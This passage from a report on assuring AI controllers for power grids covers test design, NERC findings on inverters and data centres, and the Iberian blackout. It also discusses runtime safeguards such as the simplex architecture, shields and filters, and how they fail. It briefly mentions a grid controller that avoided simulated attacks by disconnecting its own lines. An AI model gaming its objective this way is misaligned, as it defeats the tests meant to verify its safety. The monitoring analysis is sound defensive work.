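Even the score of 0.991 depends on information that a relay would not have. Oelhaf and colleagues cut each recording to 80 milliseconds on either side of the start of the fault, using the exact time from the simulator. A working relay has to detect the fault first, and the score does not include detection errors. They disclose this, but a reader who saw only the score could easily take it for the performance of a complete relay.

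Scores also rise if test cases closely resemble training cases. Each simulated fault yields 29 overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds, and neighbouring windows share three-quarters of their data. If a researcher shuffled all the windows and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test window would overlap with windows in the training data. The network could then score well by recognising faults from its training data. Oelhaf and colleagues prevent this by keeping all windows from one fault together, in either the training set or the test set.

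The choice of measure can hide failures too. A program that always answered "no fault starts in this window" would be right 89.7% of the time and would never identify a fault. The neural network raised 3 false alarms in 117,286 windows from before a fault. At that rate, a relay that examined 200 windows a second would raise a false alarm about every three minutes, unless it waited for several alarms in a row. The test also left out harmless events that can look like faults, such as the surge of current when a transformer switches on.

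Testing on clean data overstates the accuracy of some models more than others. When the measurements were distorted, the neural network's error in locating faults rose from 10.2% to as much as 24.4% of the line's length. A conventional method that used measurements from both ends of the line had an error of only 5.4% on clean data, though it was also given the line's true electrical properties and the identity of the faulty line. Without that comparison, a reader might assume the neural network was the best available choice.

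### What a test report must state

Oelhaf and colleagues propose a minimum reporting package for protection studies, which they describe as a checklist and not a certificate for deployment. Extended to other AI models that act on infrastructure, it would require a test report to state:

- the task, the action that follows from the model's output, and the errors that could cause harm;
- the software version and settings;
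- the equipment and conditions in the test, and any important conditions it left out;
- the source of the data and, for a simulator, the range over which engineers compared it with the real system;
- every input, when it would be available in real use, and the time allowed for a decision;
- how the testers separated training cases from test cases, and which cases they excluded;
- results for each kind of condition, including the worst case and tests with noisy or missing inputs;
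- how the present method did on the same cases, and whether it had the same information.

If a report leaves out one of these items, the regulator should assume the less favourable possibility. For example, if a supplier doesn't say how it separated its training and test cases, the model's score may only show that it recognises familiar data.

### TAIGR and other American test programmes

Idaho National Laboratory set up Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) to identify and reduce the risks of AI in grid operations. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that many suppliers at its first workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate those risks. The laboratory and its partners then launched AMARANTH, with Department of Energy funding, to address the industry's main concerns about safety and resilience.

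TAIGR is voluntary and follows the model of an existing programme that tests industrial control systems for security weaknesses. It can use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which operates at up to 138 kilovolts. Its working groups plan to develop test procedures with utilities and suppliers. TAIGR does not appear to have published any test results, so it is evidence that the industry wants a common method, but not that any AI model is safe.

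Another American test bed, Mjölnir, tests models against deliberate attacks. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that utilities and suppliers can upload a model, attack it in several ways and compare its robustness with that of other models. These tests could show whether an intruder can fool the feeder controller with false readings, but not whether the controller copes with an ordinary storm.

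### A test plan for the solar feeder

Before any testing, the utility should fix the controller's software version, its inputs and the pass criteria. The utility can then replay recorded data, holding back whole weeks for the test because neighbouring five-minute readings are so similar. The controller should receive the weather forecasts that were available at the time, not the weather that followed.

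Next, the utility should validate its simulator on both sunny and cloudy days. For exports above the old limit, it would need measurements from a test bed or from short, supervised tests on the street. The fallback in the plan below is a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts per home. With a near-end voltage of up to 1.02, that limit keeps the far end below 1.05 even if the cable's resistance is 0.14 ohms.

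| Test | Setting | Conditions | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet holiday | Simulator | Full sun, with demand lower than on any training day | Voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Storm | Simulator | The utility reroutes supply, and near-end voltage jumps from 0.98 to 1.02 | Voltage returns to the band at the next decision |
| Sensor fault | Simulator, then hardware | The far-end meter freezes or reads 0.02 too low | Controller detects the fault or the fallback takes over within ten minutes |
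| Wrong records | Simulator | Resistance is 0.14 ohms, but the controller's records give 0.1 | Voltage stays within the band |
| Wrong records and sensor fault | Simulator | Both errors at once | Voltage stays within the band |
| Lost messages | Hardware-in-the-loop | Commands arrive ten minutes late or not at all | Inverters return to 1.5 kilowatts |
| Inverter trips | Full-scale test bed | Voltage rises until the inverters disconnect | They do not reconnect together and repeat the cycle |
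| Common failure | Simulator of the wider grid | 1,000 copies cut 80 kilowatts each at once | The grid stays stable without 80 megawatts |

In the storm test, a limit of 5.6 kilowatts per home is safe until the utility reroutes the supply. The voltage at the far end of the street then jumps to 1.09 per unit, and the safe limit falls to 2.4 kilowatts. Even a perfect controller leaves the voltage too high for up to five minutes, because it has to wait for its next decision. If five minutes is too long, the street also needs a faster protective device.

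The two errors in the combined test can hide each other. When each home exports 4 kilowatts and the near end is at nominal voltage, the far end is at 1.07 times nominal. The faulty meter shows 1.05, exactly what the wrong records predict, so a controller that compares the two will find no problem. A digital twin updated from this meter would miss the errors too. The utility could catch them by also using voltage readings from the homes' inverters.

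Testers should make each test harder until the controller fails, for example by raising the resistance in small steps. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this "limit discovery" and applies it to language models. The utility can then see how much margin the controller has, which it can't learn from a simple pass.

The utility can estimate how often the controller would fail on the street by multiplying its failure rate in these deliberately difficult tests by how often such conditions occur there. If the controller fails in 3 of 100 simulated storms and the street has five such storms a year, the utility should expect a failure about every seven years, which would miss a target of one in ten years.

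An outside team should write some of the scenarios and keep them secret from the supplier, so that the supplier cannot tune the controller to them. The team should also vary the rules that generate the faults, because new scenarios alone would not have stopped the L2RPN controller from avoiding attacks by disconnecting its own lines.

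## Poorly modelled algorithms already connected to infrastructure

A new AI controller would join a grid that already contains millions of automatic controls, and planners cannot reliably predict how these will behave in a disturbance. Most are conventional software made of thresholds, timers and control loops, rather than AI. They are still useful evidence about AI because they show what happened when companies connected many automatic controls without checking how they would behave together. Much of this evidence comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and Canada.

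### How an inverter responds to a fault

Coal, gas and nuclear power stations use synchronous generators, whose heavy rotors turn in step with the grid. If a short circuit pulls the voltage down for a tenth of a second, the rotors keep turning and the generators push extra current into the grid, regardless of any software. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, whose response to the same short circuit depends on their software.

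The software measures voltage and frequency continuously. If the voltage drops below a threshold, say 0.9 times nominal, the inverter enters *ride-through* mode, in which it stays connected but follows different rules for how much current to supply. Depending on its settings, it may support the voltage or stop supplying power until the voltage recovers. If the voltage stays too low or too high for longer than a set time, the inverter trips and may take minutes to reconnect. A solar plant also has a central controller with its own thresholds and delays.

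A fault distorts the voltage wave, so a very quick measurement of frequency may be wrong, and an inverter could trip at a frequency the grid never reached. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), an alert to grid companies and plant owners, recommends filters or time delays to prevent such trips.

The grid can easily withstand the loss of one inverter. But suppose a short circuit pulls down the voltage across a region with 1,000 megawatts of solar power, and every plant trips at the same default threshold. Even if a relay correctly clears the fault in a tenth of a second, the grid loses all 1,000 megawatts along with the line. An N-1 study that removed only the line would not account for the lost solar power. Shared defaults are plausible because a NERC (2025) survey of plant owners found that five manufacturers had supplied 83% of the capacity.

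Inverters can also disturb one another. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that engineers understand individual inverters well but not the effects of running thousands in parallel. In 2021, voltage oscillations appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason in northern Scotland, where wind farms supply most of the power.

### Losses that planners neither predicted nor reproduced

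NERC issued its inverter alert on 20 May 2025 at Level 3, its highest level. Since 2016, it had analysed major events in which grids lost a total of more than 15,000 megawatts of generation. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce the plants' behaviour in later simulations.

The failure to reproduce the events is more worrying than the failure to predict them. A planner may fail to predict an event because nobody thought of that fault. But in the later studies, the engineers knew which fault had occurred, and their models still did not behave as the real plants had.

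NERC's survey report, published in April 2025, counts ten disturbances over nine years, with a combined loss of nearly 15,000 megawatts, an average of about 1,500 each. About 10,000 megawatts of this was lost between 2020 and 2024. The report lists poor models and poor study practices among the contributing causes.

The survey asked owners how they had set their equipment, and about 66% of the protection settings they reported did not allow the inverters to use their full capability. An inverter that could have stayed connected through a dip might therefore trip because someone had entered a narrower limit. NERC accepts that some margin may be necessary to protect equipment and staff.

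For 150 plants, the report compares the settings that owners reported from the field with those in two computer models, the owner's model file and the model of the whole grid that planners use. It does not give a single figure for the share of plants with poor models.

| Setting | Field setting matches owner's model | Field setting matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
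| How strongly it responds when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Voltage below which ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage above which ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

Planners thus had the reported low-voltage threshold for only about one plant in four. Some mismatches may be mistakes in the survey forms, since many owners needed manufacturers or consultants to fill them in. Even so, planners can't learn how a plant will behave from an owner who doesn't know its settings.

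For the low-voltage threshold, the owners' model files matched the model values they entered in the survey 93% of the time. Both sets of model data differed from the equipment, so a planner who only checked whether the files were consistent would have found little wrong.

In the alert, NERC reports that plant owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations and that many could not readily supply basic facts about their equipment. It asks them to keep records of these facts, compare their models with measurements, and track every change in firmware, the software built into the equipment. A firmware update can reset control settings to the factory defaults. A plant could therefore pass its tests, receive an update months later and respond differently to the next fault without anyone intending the change.

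Progress on mandatory modelling rules has been slow. NERC's project on standards for more detailed simulation models was on hold in August 2026, according to Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' equipment can cause the same problem. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, which switches the computers to batteries within a fraction of a cycle when the grid voltage sags. Diesel generators then start if needed. The computers keep running, so the data centre's operator sees a success. But the grid has lost a large customer, and its power stations are producing more power than the remaining customers are using, which raises frequency and voltage.

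On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Breakers at each end tried to restore the line three times, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, which grid operators had not anticipated, according to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*.

Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains the mechanism in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip. The data centres had counters that typically switch a site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. Automatic reclosing is standard practice for utilities, and counting disturbances is a sensible way to protect computers, but nobody had coordinated the two.

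Companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites disconnected together, although Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. A thousand copies of one feeder controller might do the same.

The next loss of about 1,500 megawatts came in February 2025, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports preliminary findings from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 am, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Relays cleared each fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Data centres then dropped 2,970 megawatts of load. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts disconnected.

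PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. That was nearly 4% of its demand, or the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

The first wave began three seconds after a failed attempt to restore the line. That timing would fit the disturbance counters seen in 2024, but Wharton attributes the loss only to how the sites' equipment probably rides through voltage changes.

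Eleven weeks earlier, on 4 May 2026, NERC had issued another Level 3 alert after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks them to take seven actions:

1. Collect the data needed to model each site, including its battery-supply settings, how fast its demand can change, what makes it disconnect and when it reconnects.
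2. Study how much of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and which faults could make many sites drop out at once.
3. Widen the definition of a "qualified change", which triggers a new review of the site's effect on the grid.
4. Set up a commissioning process that tests the site and checks its model against what the owner actually built.
5. Make sure that routine faults do not cut off these customers, and work with the sites to help them ride through such faults.
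6. Install recorders that capture each site's electrical behaviour during disturbances.
7. Set up communications with the sites and give them instructions when needed to prevent emergencies.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions it lists. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that companies "must implement" these actions, which contradicts the alert.

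The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. PJM's proposal includes ride-through provisions meant to prevent a repeat of the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. NERC's first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027.

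The October draft of NERC's standards covered sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The size threshold leaves a gap because twenty sites of 49 megawatts each could drop 980 megawatts together without any of them being covered.

### Automatic controls in the Iberian blackout

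At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, chaired by two people from unaffected grid companies. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the ENTSO-E report, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Automatic controls contributed at several stages. Conventional power stations, slow manual switching and Spain's own rules also contributed.

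About half an hour before the collapse, voltage and power on the Iberian grid began to swing 0.63 times a second. Bialek traces this oscillation to the controls of a single renewable plant, which the investigators did not name. A slower, familiar type of oscillation followed. Operators damped both, partly by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but these measures raised the voltage because lightly loaded transmission lines push it up.

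Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not help lower the voltage. They ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in a set ratio to their output regardless of the voltage, so when a plant produced less, it also absorbed less.

The voltage formula for the solar feeder shows why this matters. On the feeder, the homes' exports raise the voltage, so it falls if their inverters trip. A transmission line has far more reactance than resistance, and the effect can be the opposite. Suppose a solar plant sends 700 megawatts down a 400-kilovolt line with a resistance of 3 ohms and a reactance of 30 ohms, while absorbing 140 megavars of reactive power. Ignoring the line's own reactive power, its effect on the voltage is roughly

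ΔV/V ≈ (3 × 700 − 30 × 140) / 400² ≈ −0.013

The plant lowers the voltage by about 5 kilovolts while it runs. If it trips to protect itself from high voltage, the voltage at neighbouring plants rises by about 5 kilovolts, and they may then trip too.

Spain had such a cascade. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute after 12:32. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts tripped near Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed by 928 megawatts in several provinces over the next two seconds. By 12:33:24, the Iberian Peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

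Some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. The voltage on Spain's transmission grid stayed below its 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18, by which time all these plants had tripped. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Rooftop solar systems also tripped as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see their output. According to Bialek, the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group had tripped.

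The automatic scheme for disconnecting customers worked as designed, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers during an overvoltage raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout. The scheme is still a good example of a control that passes verification but fails validation.

Conventional plants and manual controls performed poorly too. Several large conventional generators did not provide the required voltage support. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants were not required to stay connected above that voltage. Operators manually switched *shunt reactors*, coils that lower the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and there was no time to reconnect it.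 The panel's recommendations include automatic switching.

Portugal's experience suggests that the settings mattered more than the technology. Its wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt help to control voltage, and none of its generators tripped until Spain's collapse reached it. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid was secure under the N-1 rule. That rule covers the loss of any single component, but in this collapse each loss caused the next.

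### How little is known about AI in use

These investigations attribute the disturbances to settings, counters and control loops, and none identifies a learned model as a cause. The closest example to optimising software is from Spain, where market schedules caused fast changes in generators' output, according to POWER Magazine. ENTSO-E found that some of these changes affected voltage about as quickly as switching equipment in or out.

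Software that trades electricity could cause the same kind of swing. Suppose 10,000 homes have 5-kilowatt batteries that run the same trading program. When the price jumps, every battery switches from charging to discharging, and the grid must absorb a 100-megawatt swing within seconds, even though each trade is right for the battery's owner. Planners could look up the price that triggers the switch in a fixed rule, but a learned program might switch at a price that nobody had tested.

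Nobody has blamed a learned model for these events, but that is weak evidence that such models are harmless, because investigators may not know where to look. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* warns of limited visibility of where and how organisations use AI, how much they depend on it, and whether they could recover if it failed. NERC's 2026 alert asks whether a data centre will be used for AI training, but not whether a learned model controls its cooling or power demand.

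RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with further work on food and telecommunications. They plan to track how much each sector uses AI, what could make that use fragile, and how well organisations have prepared for failures. The project has not yet produced the inventory that regulators would need to find, for example, every utility running the same faulty model.

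### NERC's procedure as a template for AI

NERC's two alerts contain most of a procedure for connecting an AI controller. The procedure starts with an *as-built model*, which describes the equipment as installed, including any differences from the design. It ends with a rule that the operator must go through another review after a *qualified change*.

| Step | What NERC asks for | On the solar feeder |
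|---|---|---|
| As-built model | Installed settings, protective devices and reconnection times | The measured cable, the homes' inverter settings, and the controller's exact version and fallback |
| Validation | Comparison of the model with the real equipment's responses | Simulated and measured voltages on sunny and cloudy days |
| Commissioning test | Full load, no load, and voltage 10% above and below nominal where possible, with the computers running | High and low exports, small changes in supply voltage, a frozen meter and a lost connection |
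| Fault recorder | Continuous recording, with more detail when a disturbance triggers it | Every input and export limit, with rapid voltage readings whenever the voltage nears the edge of its band |
| Qualified change | New review after growth, changed settings or a significantly different use | New review after more homes add solar, the supplier retrains the model, or the utility uses it to trade electricity |

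Planners often have to represent an inverter with a simplified model, but the utility could run an exact copy of the AI feeder controller in its simulator. That works only if the supplier provides the copy and doesn't update the deployed version without telling the utility. Unannounced updates are easy to make when the model runs in the cloud.

Other parts of the procedure need changes. A planner can ask an inverter's owner for its trip voltage and delay, but can't tell from a neural network's thousands of parameters when it will cut exports. The utility would need to rely more on tests that record what the controller does across a wide range of inputs.

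The definition of a qualified change has to mention retraining explicitly, because retraining can alter the controller's behaviour while leaving every listed setting the same. If every retraining required a full review, a controller retrained daily, like the one in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, would need about 90 reviews in three months. Its operator would have to retrain less often or agree in advance which changes need only a short test.

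According to Savalia, the Texas grid operator ERCOT tells planners who doubt a data centre's trip settings to model the site as disconnecting whenever the voltage falls below 0.75 times nominal for 20 milliseconds, and as staying off for the rest of the simulation. A site that documents better performance is modelled accordingly, which puts the burden of proof on the company that has the information. Planners could apply a similar rule to feeder controllers. If a supplier cannot show what its controller does when it loses its connection, the planner could assume that every copy cuts exports to zero at once.

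### Whether the bar for AI is too high

An AI supplier could reasonably object that a utility might demand years of failure-free operation from the feeder controller, although inverters and data centres never had to meet such a standard. Many of them joined the grid with inaccurate models, and their owners could not readily look up their settings. The grid also survived most of the resulting disturbances. In July 2026, the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

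Strict requirements could also have blocked useful technology. Bialek recalls that around 2010, engineers generally agreed that wind and solar could not exceed about 20 to 25% of a grid's supply without serious problems. Ireland's limit is now 80%. Engineers still do not fully understand how thousands of inverters interact, so a rule requiring that understanding first would have prevented this increase.

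However, the low standard contributed to a blackout across two countries, and owners now have to find and correct settings in equipment that is already running. Savalia expects some changes to data centres to take years and acknowledges that some existing equipment cannot ride through faults. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

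The industry also repeated an earlier mistake. In 2019, after similar trips, PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverters. Data centres then grew large enough to cause the same problem from the demand side before any binding standard covered them. AI controllers could be next, and they can spread faster because a supplier can install them on existing equipment with a software update.

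The record therefore supports stricter evidence requirements for conventional controls more than it supports looser ones for AI. But it does not support every demand that a regulator might make. Planners lacked correct settings, models that matched the equipment, recordings of faults, and notice of changes, not proof that inverters fail less than once in 100 million hours. A utility can obtain all four kinds of information for an AI controller at modest cost before it installs thousands of copies. A trial on one street would need less evidence because less is at stake.

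The supplier is right to complain of unfairness if the utility applies these requirements only to AI. A conventional program that could cut exports on 40,000 feeders at once would endanger the grid as much as a neural network with the same authority, and it should have to pass the same commissioning test.

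## Automatic limits and human approval as safeguards

A utility that cannot show how rarely a neural network makes dangerous decisions can put a safeguard between the network and the equipment, either an automatic check on each command or a person who has to approve it. Much of the evidence the utility needs is then about the safeguard rather than the network.

Suppose the feeder controller proposes an unsafe export limit ten times a year, and the utility will accept one overvoltage in ten years. The safeguard may then miss at most one unsafe limit in 100. By the rule of three, the utility can support that claim by testing the safeguard on about 300 unsafe limits without a miss. A simulator can produce these in minutes, while a trial of an unguarded controller would take thirty years on one feeder. But the 300 limits must resemble those the controller would propose in operation, and the safeguard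 must work on the real feeder as it did in the simulator.

### The simplex architecture

A common design of this kind is the *simplex architecture*. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system. A simple, trusted controller can take over in dangerous situations, and a safety monitor switches between the two. Engineers developed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. On the solar feeder, the neural network would be the high-performance controller, and the trusted one could be a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts per home.

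Some fighter aircraft have a similar system to stop pilots from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The monitor has to start the manoeuvre while the aircraft still has enough height to complete it. The feeder's monitor also has to switch before the voltage reaches 1.05. If a new limit takes a minute to reach the inverters, and the voltage can rise by 0.01 in that minute, the monitor has to switch at 1.04.

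With this design, the utility needs strong evidence about the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, but much less about the neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that some engineers verify these simpler parts heavily so that they can certify a controller they could not certify on its own. This works well if there is an obviously safe action, such as a low export limit, but other systems may not have one. Waymo's cars stopped when in doubt, which blocked firefighters in San Francisco, and no single setting of a transmission grid is safe after every possible outage.

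*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) addresses this difficulty by checking the backup controller during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand. The backup controller proposes a series of commands, and a trusted program checks this plan before the system relies on it. If a new plan fails the check, the system can still use the last one that passed. The system can therefore tolerate mistakes in the backup controller, provided the program that checks its plans is correct.

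In the classic design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. On the feeder, this could mean that a single cloudless holiday deprives households of years of extra exports. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that can return control to the neural network and retrain it after unsafe behaviour. Phan, Grosu and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining creates a new version of the network, but the evidence about the monitor and the trusted controller still applies.

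Tests and proofs done before deployment are still useful here because they help engineers choose the monitor's thresholds, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

### Checking each export limit

A *shield* lets the learned controller choose actions and replaces only those that fail a check. A *safety filter* works similarly but usually changes an action as little as possible, for example by lowering a proposed export limit from 5 kilowatts to 4.

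On the feeder, a filter could enforce this condition before it sends each limit:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ maximum voltage − margin

The measured voltage is read at the far end of the line. The predicted rise is how much the voltage would increase if every home raised its exports from their present level to the new limit. With a cable resistance of 0.1 ohms, each extra kilowatt per home raises the voltage by 1.25% of nominal.

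Suppose the near end is at nominal voltage and each home exports 2 kilowatts, so the far-end meter reads 1.025. The controller proposes a limit of 4 kilowatts. The predicted rise of 0.025 would bring the voltage to 1.05. With a margin of 0.01, the filter accepts at most 1.04, so it lowers the limit to 3.2 kilowatts. The margin reduces each home's exports by up to 0.8 kilowatts.

The margin has to cover errors in the meter and in the prediction. If the cable's resistance is really 0.14 ohms, the far end is at 1.035 when each home exports 2 kilowatts. The filter allows another 0.4 kilowatts per home, which raises the true voltage to 1.042, still within the band. A check that calculated the voltage from the cable records alone would have allowed exports of 3.2 kilowatts per home and a true voltage of 1.056. The measurement helps because it already reflects the true resistance at the present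 level of exports, so an error in the recorded resistance affects only the predicted change.

The filter helps less after a cloudy spell. If each home exports only 0.5 kilowatts, the filter allows 3 kilowatts, and the voltage reaches 1.0525 when the sun comes out. The utility could prevent this by never setting the limit more than 1 kilowatt above present exports, but exports would then recover more slowly after each cloud. With that limit, the error in the predicted rise would be at most 0.005, which leaves another 0.005 for errors in the meter.

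The condition cannot prevent every harm. After a sudden jump in the supply voltage, the filter, like the controller, can't respond until its next check. Each home would lose 3.2 kilowatts if the margin were large enough to absorb the 0.04 jump in the storm test. The condition also doesn't limit how many feeders cut their exports at once, so the utility needs a separate rule for that.

### A shielded controller on a simulated grid

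*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a safety shield on simulated grids from the L2RPN contests. The learned controller could disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated the grid one step ahead. If any line would have carried more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocked the action and the controller did nothing instead.

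Malik ran 20 stress tests on a grid with 14 substations. Each test forced a line out of service and lasted up to 200 steps. One version of the controller had two levels. A learned policy chose a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower level carried it out.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average blocked actions per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
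| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled how long the simpler controller survived. It was meant to keep lines below 98% of their limits, but their peak load still averaged 114%. Blocking a bad action doesn't relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. Because the shield looks one step ahead, it may also miss an overload that develops slowly, as Malik acknowledges. These results contradict Malik's description of safety under the shield as independent of how good the learned policy is.

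The perfect survival record in the last row is probably due more to the two-level controller than to its shield, which intervened about once every four tests. Malik doesn't report how this controller performed in the stress tests without a shield. On a larger grid that none of the controllers had trained on, every version survived all 200 steps, including the one with neither a shield nor a second level. This result is encouraging for the controllers but isn't evidence that the shield made them safer.

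A shield also can't make a poor controller good. In normal conditions, random actions behind a shield kept the small grid running for an average of 102 steps, compared with 164 for the learned controller without a shield.

Like the controllers in the L2RPN contests, the shield could test each action in the same simulator that then carried it out. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast, reliable approximation.

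### Using an approximation only to save work

Operators don't have time to repeat the full N-1 calculation for every line after each proposed action, so they commonly use a quick linear approximation to decide which line losses they can skip checking. If the approximation is wrong, they may not check a loss that would overload another line.

Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, uses the approximation to save work but never as proof of safety. For each proposal, the program takes four steps:

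1. It scores every possible line loss with the approximation. A higher score means a worse predicted overload.
2. It picks a random sample of the losses and runs the full calculation on each.
3. From this sample, it finds the highest score below which it can be 90% confident that at most 15% of the losses would cause an overload.
4. It runs the full calculation on every loss above that score and skips the rest.

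Finding no overloads in the sample limits how common they are likely to be among the skipped losses, just as a clean record does under the rule of three. If more than 15% of the skipped losses would cause an overload, a random sample of 15 would have less than a 9% chance of containing none of them. When the approximation is poor, the program finds overloads in the sample and skips fewer losses, which increases computing time rather than reducing safety.

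On three public test grids with up to 1,354 buses, the method needed 29 to 75% fewer full calculations than a complete check. Manoharan also compared it with simpler methods on the largest grid, after conditions had shifted from those in the historical data.

| Method | Skipped losses that would cause an overload | Full calculations, as a share of a complete check |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation alone | 33.5% | 1% |
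| Approximation with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off score based on past data | 67.1% | Under 1% |
| Random sample for each proposal | 1.1% | 47% |

The 10% margin made no difference because the approximation was badly wrong. When this grid was under stress, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of a group of losses that each caused one. A margin only protects against errors smaller than itself, so the feeder's margin of 0.01 would not help much if the meter were wrong by 0.05.

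In another experiment, on a 300-bus grid, Manoharan introduced a controller that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule. The share of line losses that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. The method kept that share to 4.3% among the losses it skipped, but it had to run 84% of the full calculations to do so.

Even so, the method doesn't establish that a grid meets the N-1 rule, because it may accept overloads after up to 15% of the losses it considers skippable. A stricter target requires a larger sample. A 1% target would need a sample of at least 230 losses, but the smallest test grid has only 173, so the program would have to check them all. Manoharan recommends always checking the most damaging losses in full, and doesn't offer the method as a replacement where rules require a complete check. The method covers overloaded lines but not voltages, and Manoharan hasn't yet tested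 it with a learned controller.

The guarantee depends on the full calculation being right. If the utility's records give the wrong capacity for a line, every calculation in the random sample will repeat the error.

### Common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* happens when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose the feeder's far-end meter reads 0.02 too low. The true voltage is 1.045, but the controller and the filter both receive a reading of 1.025. The filter allows another 1.2 kilowatts per home, and the true voltage rises to 1.06. The controller and the filter both classify the new limit as safe, but their matching results are not evidence of safety because both rely on the same faulty meter.

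A few errors shared by the controller and the filter can matter more than all the others. Suppose two of the controller's ten unsafe limits a year result from bad readings that the filter also uses, and the filter misses both but catches 99% of the other eight. About 2.1 unsafe limits get through each year, compared with 0.1 if the filter caught 99% of all ten. Cutting the filter's miss rate on the other eight from 1% to 0.1% would only reduce the total to about 2.0.

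*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a feeder and found that checks using independent meter readings approved far fewer unsafe requests when shared data were corrupted.

A utility can test for this weakness by listing everything the filter shares with the controller, such as meters, cable records, communication links and software. It can then corrupt each one in a simulator and see whether the filter still blocks unsafe limits. On the example street, the filter could return to a limit of 1.5 kilowatts per home whenever readings from the far-end meter didn't match those from the homes' inverters.

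Requiring human approval doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an operator whose screen shows the faulty reading of 1.025 will also think the new limit is safe.

### What an operator needs in order to refuse

To stop an unsafe export limit, an operator has to notice it, understand why it is unsafe, have enough time to respond and be free to refuse. If any of these is missing, approval is a formality. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act asks developers to help human overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on AI. However, awareness doesn't give an operator more time or better data.

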